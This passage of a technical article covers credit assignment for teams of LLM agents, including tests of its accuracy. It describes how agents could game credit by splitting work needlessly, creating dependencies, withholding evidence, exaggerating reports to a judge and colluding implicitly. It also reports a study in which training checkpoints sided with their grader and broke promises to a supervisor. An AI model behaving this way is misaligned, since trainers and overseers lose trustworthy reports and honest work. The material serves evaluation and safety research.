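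Deep Funding is less exposed to this trick because its credit starts as a fixed sum at the top of the graph, so an empty package that lists a library as a dependency has no credit to pass down. Optimism's program counted dependents but required them to be active blockchain projects.

A project can still create dependencies of its own. In Gitcoin's example, go-ethereum passes $7,000 to its dependencies. If its developers moved some of their code into a separate package that earned half of the dependency weight, they would get $3,500 back at the expense of outside libraries. But splitting can hurt a project that has to meet a minimum standard. Gitcoin reports that a project called Grow the Pie had divided its code into three repositories, none of which met the standard by itself.

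### Betting on one's own originality

Deep Funding's market is supposed to make manipulation expensive. A project that bids its own UP token up to $1 loses money if jurors score its originality at 0.8, because the token then pays only 80 cents.

The defense works only if the loss is larger than the extra funding. Suppose go-ethereum's share of the pool is $35,000 and the price starts at the jurors' 0.8. Pushing it to 1.0 lets the project keep the $7,000 that would have gone to its dependencies. If the price rises evenly as the project buys, it pays 90 cents per token on average and loses 10 cents on each. In general, if G is the project's share of the pool, o the jurors' score and n the number of tokens it has to buy, then

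profit = (1 − o) × (G − n/2)

Whatever the jurors' score, the push is therefore profitable unless the project has to buy more than 2G tokens, which here is 70,000 tokens at a cost of $63,000. At the time of Gitcoin's update, all trades in the round totaled $1,500. If 1,500 tokens were enough to move the price to $1, the project would lose $150 to gain $7,000.

Opposing traders need less money, because when UP costs 90 cents, the matching DOWN token costs only 10. They could take the opposite side of all 70,000 tokens for about $7,000. That is small for a $350,000 round, but more than four times what traders had bet on all 98 projects.

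The organizers can add liquidity, which makes the price harder to move, but Gitcoin acknowledges that the amount of liquidity has too much influence on the final weights. Prices swing wildly when there is too little liquidity, and when there is too much, they hardly change, so honest traders can't correct a bad starting price.

Timing is another weakness. Gasquez warns that projects may have an incentive to trade at the last minute, because the grant can be worth more than the trading loss. If the closing price determines the payment, a project can buy just before the market closes, when nobody has time to respond. If the payment depended on the average price over the last week instead, raising the price by 0.2 for one hour would increase the project's funding by about $42 rather than $7,000. Gasquez also fears that entering early matters more than having a good model. If so, skilled model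 builders may stay away, leaving fewer traders to oppose manipulation.

The organizers can override suspicious prices with an evaluator's judgment. They would probably notice a push to 1.0, but a push from 0.8 to 0.85 would be harder to detect and would still be worth $1,750. The market defense is sound for a busy market with small grants, but this round had large grants and very little trading.

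### The same moves in a team of agents

Each of the tactics above has a counterpart in training, because agents' credit can depend on how they divide work and what they tell each other.

**Needless subtasks.** An agent can inflate its share by splitting one job into several steps that all have to happen, as in the example of editing and saving a patch. This is an inference from the mathematics of splitting. The closest observed behavior is the form-filling web agent's. Kimi K2.5's reward for launching subagents could also have encouraged needless ones, but neither case involved a share of the result.

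A trainer can treat all the work in one role as a single contribution, however many subtasks the role contains. This is harder when the orchestrator creates the roles, because it controls which contributors are counted.

**Self-made dependencies.** A locator could save its findings in an unusual format that only its own conversion script can read. Removing the script would make the repair fail, so the script would earn credit for solving a problem the locator had created. In the tea spam, people created dependencies to earn a reward, but it is also an inference that agents in training would do the same.

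**Withheld information.** Yokoo and colleagues give an example in which one agent has skill *a*, another has skills *b* and *c*, and the result requires *a* and either *b* or *c*. If the rule credits each skill separately, *a* gets 2/3 and *b* and *c* get 1/6 each, so the second agent receives 1/3. If that agent hides *c*, *b* becomes indispensable and the agent's share rises to 1/2.

A search agent could do the same with two pieces of evidence that each identify the fault. Reporting only one would raise its share from 1/3 to 1/2, but the team would have no backup if that piece were wrong. This move is also inferred. Crediting the agent as a whole removes the incentive to withhold evidence, because the agent gets 1/2 whether it reports one piece or both.

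When a judge model assigns credit, an agent can get more of it by writing reports that make its work look important. Researchers have observed models in training tailoring their output to a grader, but only in models working alone. It is an inference that agents on a team would do the same to increase their share of the credit.

Comparing fresh attempts at the same message, as C3 does, protects against the first three moves. Each attempt's credit depends on how often the whole team succeeds after it, so making a step indispensable earns no credit unless the team succeeds more often.

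### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model aim more for what its grader rewards. Behavior alone can't answer this, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its user act the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

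In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while the other set reversed these preferences. If the model's style changed with the grader's supposed preference, it was siding with the grader. Other versions of the experiment replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

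The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, late checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

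A second experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate near 87% before it read any documents, so the main change was that it became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. This means the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

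Models trained to cheat on tests also shifted more toward the grader's preferred style. After such training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues also collected more direct evidence. According to Anthropic's documentation, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to satisfy it. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the study, a user asks a late checkpoint for an odd number, but the model answers 4 after a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even numbers.

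None of these experiments divided credit among agents, but they give trainers a reason to expect trouble when a judge reads subagents' reports, as in LEAD-RL, because the judge is then grading text that the subagents wrote. The judge should check each report against the search results or the code rather than rely on the agent's own account of how useful it was.

### Collusion without an agreement

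People who inflate each other's shares usually have to find partners, agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it. Agents that share one set of weights don't need to do any of this, because training makes behavior that earned more credit more likely, whether or not the model understands why it did. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about single models, which can learn to take highly rewarded actions without any concept of a reward.

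Suppose all eight rollouts of a repair succeed, and in two of them the patch-writer splits its work into two necessary steps. If the trainer adds up each agent's Shapley shares, the patch-writer gets 0.633 in those two rollouts and 0.517 in the other six. After GRPO's normalization, the two split rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if only the two had succeeded. The model will therefore split its work more often, even though nobody intended to exploit the rule.

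Whether training discourages splitting a patch into two steps depends on how the trainer adds up the credit. If each step receives only its own share, both get 0.317, less than the 0.517 for an undivided patch, so training discourages the split. With leave-one-out credit, each step gets the full 0.9, and training does not discourage the split in this way.

Roles can also learn to inflate each other's credit. In SHARP, the planner's credit depends on the average credit of its workers. Suppose a developer kept that rule but had a judge set the workers' credit based on their reports. If the planner happened to tell the workers to emphasize the importance of their findings, and the judge believed them, the planner and the workers would all get more credit. Training would then make the planner more likely to give that instruction and the workers more likely to follow it. Because one model plays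 every role, exaggeration learned by one worker could also spread to the others.

A fixed total limits inflation, since the agents can't all increase their shares of the same 0.9 at once. Judged scores with no fixed total can all be inflated together. After normalization, exaggeration earns no extra reward once every rollout contains the same amount of it, but by then the model has already learned to exaggerate, and comparing those rollouts doesn't train it to stop.

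## Testing whether the credit is right and whether it helps

A credit scheme can fail in two ways, and each needs its own test. The shares of credit may not match how much each contribution affected the outcome, or training on them may produce a team no better than one trained on the outcome alone.

Accurate shares can be useless for training. For example, a share that never varies cancels out when the trainer normalizes each role's rewards separately. Training can also work with shares that are badly wrong. If an error adds 0.5 to every score the locator gets, a good report still scores higher than a bad one, and subtracting the mean removes the error.

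HCAPO, the hindsight method, may be an example of useful but inaccurate credit. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) compared an adapted version of its scores with the results of reruns in ALFWorld. For the median run, the rank correlation was 0.02, which is consistent with chance. A judge model's scores reached 0.11, which is low but hard to attribute to chance. Yet HCAPO's developers reported a large gain over GRPO in the same environment. The rerun results were noisy because each action had only three reruns, so the test doesn't prove that HCAPO's scores contain no information.

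### Tasks with a known answer

The most direct way to check a scheme's accuracy is to compute exact Shapley shares on a task with few subtasks and compare them with the shares the scheme assigns. In the fault-repair team, only the four coalitions that include a patch need to be run. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of every share is about 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish the location's share of 0.27 from the tests' share of 0.12.

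A developer can also plant a useless subtask, such as a report that no other agent receives. Its average credit should be zero, but single comparisons will often give it nonzero credit. If the team succeeds 90% of the time with or without the report, the full run succeeds and the rerun fails in 9% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in another 9%. Averaging 100 comparisons reduces the standard error to about 0.04.

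If a judge assigns the credit, the developer should plant two versions of the useless report, one plain and one with added claims that it is important. If the judge gives the second version more credit, training on that credit would teach agents to exaggerate the importance of their work.

Planting a duplicate is trickier because the correct shares aren't obvious. Suppose a second locator delivers an exact copy of the first one's report. The correct Shapley share for each locator is then 0.083, less than half of the original 0.267. The patch's share rises from 0.517 to 0.6 and the tests' from 0.117 to 0.133, since neither depends on a particular locator any more. Leave-one-out credit should give both locators zero. The developer therefore has to work out the expected shares for the chosen rule before running the check.

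### Repeating the measurement

Credit that changes completely with new random seeds can't be accurate. Haiyue Zhang tested for this on 172 turns from 43 ALFWorld runs. At each turn, Zhang did 16 reruns each for the agent's original action and four alternatives, then another 16 each with new seeds, for 27,520 reruns in all. Zhang measured a turn's effect as the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

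The two sets of effects had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of 0.33, probably because a few turns had large effects while many had effects near zero, whose order was mostly noise. The order was more stable within single runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 in the 29 runs where it could be calculated. A trainer who uses credit to set the size of updates can tolerate some errors in the order of the near-zero turns, but someone who uses it to list the most important steps needs to check the ranking itself.

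Chen and colleagues similarly checked C3's alternative messages. They split each message's reruns into two halves and ranked the alternatives separately on each half. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed for the first message in six teams solving mathematics problems. "Signal" is the variance of the alternatives' true success rates, and "noise" is the sampling variance of an average over four reruns.

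| Team | Signal | Noise | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

Each half contains only two reruns per message, which doubles the noise, so the expected agreement is

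signal / (signal + 2 × noise)

For the two-agent chain, this gives 0.077 / 0.123 = 0.63, close to the observed 0.64. The formula is within 0.04 of the observed value for all six teams. Agreement is lower in the longer chains mainly because the first message matters less. The noise also doubles, but that has a smaller effect. For the ten-agent chain to be as reliable as the two-agent chain, each half would need roughly 100 reruns per alternative instead of two. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so a trainer would do better to use those runs on another message.

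The noise on a single credit also follows a simple rule. With n alternatives, c reruns of each and a variance of σ² between reruns, its variance is

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

At a 50% success rate, σ² is 0.25, so four alternatives with four reruns each give a standard error of 0.29. Across the six teams, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

Repeatability doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longest report is perfectly repeatable. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, points out that methods such as VinePPO and C3 don't measure how much supposedly identical reruns differ. A developer can measure this by removing the planted report that nobody reads, since its removal should change nothing.

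### C3's credit against a larger set of reruns

C3 can restore its mathematics teams from text because the program saves everything in an agent's prompt: the question, the earlier messages and a fixed template. Zhang surveyed work on agent teams up to May 2026 and found no other method among the survey's 84 entries that explicitly estimates a message's counterfactual credit.

Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of C3's credits on a two-agent team in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. For each problem, they ranked four alternative plans using 16 fresh reruns per plan and treated that ranking as the reference. C3's credits, from four separate reruns per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A second set of 16 reruns per plan reached 0.73, so C3 came close with a quarter of the reruns. A critic network trained on 400 other problems to predict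 success reached 0.29, and it stayed well below C3 even with up to four times as many training rollouts.

This is good evidence that a few reruns assign credit more accurately than a learned prediction, at least for a small critic and a short chain. However, C3 needs 16 runs per problem, while the critic needs none. The test also leaves out 21 of the 100 held-out problems, mostly because at least one method rated all four plans equally. The reference uses the same replay procedure as C3, so any error from a state that the program failed to record would affect both.

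### Giving outcome-only training the same budget

Reruns for credit use compute that could go to more ordinary rollouts, which can help a lot. Suppose a team splits its task into three subtasks and succeeds 10% of the time. With full leave-one-out reruns, eight rollouts require 24 more runs, or 32 in total. If outcome-only GRPO used all 32 as ordinary rollouts in one group, the chance that every rollout fails and the group provides no training signal would drop from 43% to 3%.

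A fair test needs two comparisons between a credit-assignment method and a baseline, one with the same number of rollouts and one with the same total compute. The first shows whether the credit contains useful information, and the second shows whether that information justifies the compute used to get it. Tokens or computing time measure this better than the number of runs, because partial reruns use less compute than full ones. The total should also include any calls to a judge.

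Both methods also need several training runs. If the final score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs of the same method, each method needs eight runs for a 2-point difference between their average scores to be two standard errors from zero.

Chen and colleagues limited C3 and two baselines to eight runs per problem. The baselines were MAGRPO, which gives one score to the whole run, and MAPPO, which uses a learned critic. Both baselines started eight separate runs, while C3 took two plans from the Reasoner and continued each with four answers from the Actor. C3 therefore produced eight final answers from 10 messages, while each baseline needed 16.

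With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. Each score is the average of five training runs, and C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO is far larger than the variation between runs. On two easier benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO scored nearly the same.

C3's lead was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The untrained model already scored 88.5% on MATH500, and C3 raised this to 89.5%, compared with 89.0% for MAGRPO before its training broke down. Averaged over four benchmarks, C3 scored 65.3% and MAGRPO 64.0%. This 1.3-point difference is weak evidence because each method had only one training run at this limit. Much of C3's large gain under the tighter limit may have come from learning to finish within it. C3 still passes the budget test because it used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO and 44% fewer than MAGRPO.

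### Shuffling the credit

Even with equal resources, a credit scheme may help for reasons unrelated to who deserves the credit, such as making some updates larger and others smaller. A shuffled-credit control tests this by keeping the same shares in each rollout but assigning them to contributions at random. In the repair team, the locator would sometimes get the patch-writer's 0.52 and sometimes the test-writer's 0.12. If training works equally well with shuffled shares, the benefit didn't come from matching shares to the right contributions.

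With three contributions, one shuffle in six leaves every share where it was. Excluding such cases would bias the control. If every share had to move, the patch-writer would always get one of the two smaller shares, 0.19 on average, and the control would penalize the most valuable work. With all six orders allowed, each contribution averages 0.3, so its share doesn't depend on its value.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, ran this control on single agents that handle orders for a simulated shop. They trained each version from the same rollouts for one update and then scored it by checks on the shop's database:

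| Reward and how the trainer spread it | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail | 0.484 |
| Partial credit for the final state, equally over all turns | 0.563 |
| The same, concentrated on turns that made measurable progress | 0.510 |
| The same, concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting turns for measured progress worked no better than crediting random turns, and spreading credit evenly across turns worked better than both. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the progress measure, which detects only changes to the database. In 98% of rollouts, all the measured progress came in a single turn, when the agent wrote its change to the database. Success usually took five to eight tool calls, including lookups, which got no credit.

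The result is evidence against this low-compute measure of progress, but not against all attempts to find the important steps. Reruns could reveal the value of a lookup. The comparison between progress turns and random turns also has a wide margin of error, from 0.10 in favor of random turns to 0.07 in favor of progress turns, so progress turns could still have a real benefit. The disadvantage of concentrating credit is better established, because it also appeared on a second benchmark and with a different family of models.

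A method called GACA decides at each step how much to rely on the final outcome and how much on a score for that step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.9% when training used only the outcome. As a control, shuffling the scores that set this balance among the steps of each run reduced success to 88.5%. About three-quarters of the 11-point gain therefore depended on applying the right balance to the right step.

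*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) tests credit on individual tokens by shuffling it and, as a second control, by using a fixed schedule that gives each part of an answer the average weight for its position. The fixed schedule shows whether a method has learned anything beyond, say, favoring the end of an answer. A similar test for a team would give each role its average share in every rollout. If that worked as well as the measured shares, the trainer could skip the reruns.

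Chen and colleagues report no shuffled-credit control for C3, so C3's lead over MAGRPO could come partly from collecting several answers to each plan, regardless of the credit each plan received.

### What published evaluations leave out

Zhang's survey of credit assignment counts 56 core methods up to July 31, 2026, and only four of them are specifically for several agents. (It classes C3 and CCPO as mixed.) The survey also audits how 42 of the papers report their experiments:

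| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with training on whole-run credit | 40 |
| A test with the credit component removed or changed | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| A figure for the extra cost of computing credit | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the 42 papers compare their method with something simpler, but fewer than half fully match the conditions, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. These proportions are a reason to doubt small published gains, though they may not hold for the whole field because the papers aren't a random sample.

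Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for many rollouts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. He expects precise credit to work better as runs get longer, which is plausible but untested. Methods are also rarely tested on the same benchmark. He proposes team tasks in which the designers deliberately change a role, a message or a set of agents and measure the effect by rerunning the task many times. Different credit methods could then be checked for accuracy in the same way.

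### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More subtasks per run without a higher success rate | Agents earn credit by splitting work or finishing easy subtasks | Credit all work in one role together, and see whether a limit on subtasks lowers success |
| Total credit rises while success stays flat | A judge rewards persuasive reports | Plant a useless report that praises itself, and rerun a sample of highly rated steps |
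| A planted useless subtask earns credit on average | Imperfect replay, or a judge that rewards effort | Repeat runs that should be identical, and compare the judge with reruns |
| Shares change greatly with new seeds | Too few reruns, or a contribution that hardly affects the outcome | Compare the signal with the noise before buying more reruns |
| Two useful subagents both get zero | Either one can replace the other | Remove both at once |
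| An early step gets no credit | Later reports still contain its findings | Rerun everything downstream of the removed step |
| Accurate shares train no better than the outcome | Normalization cancels them | Compare the agents' advantages after normalization |
| Shuffled shares work equally well | The gain comes from the size of updates or the way the runs branch | Try an even split on the same rollouts |
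| The gain disappears at equal cost | The extra runs helped, not the credit | Spend the rerun budget on ordinary rollouts |
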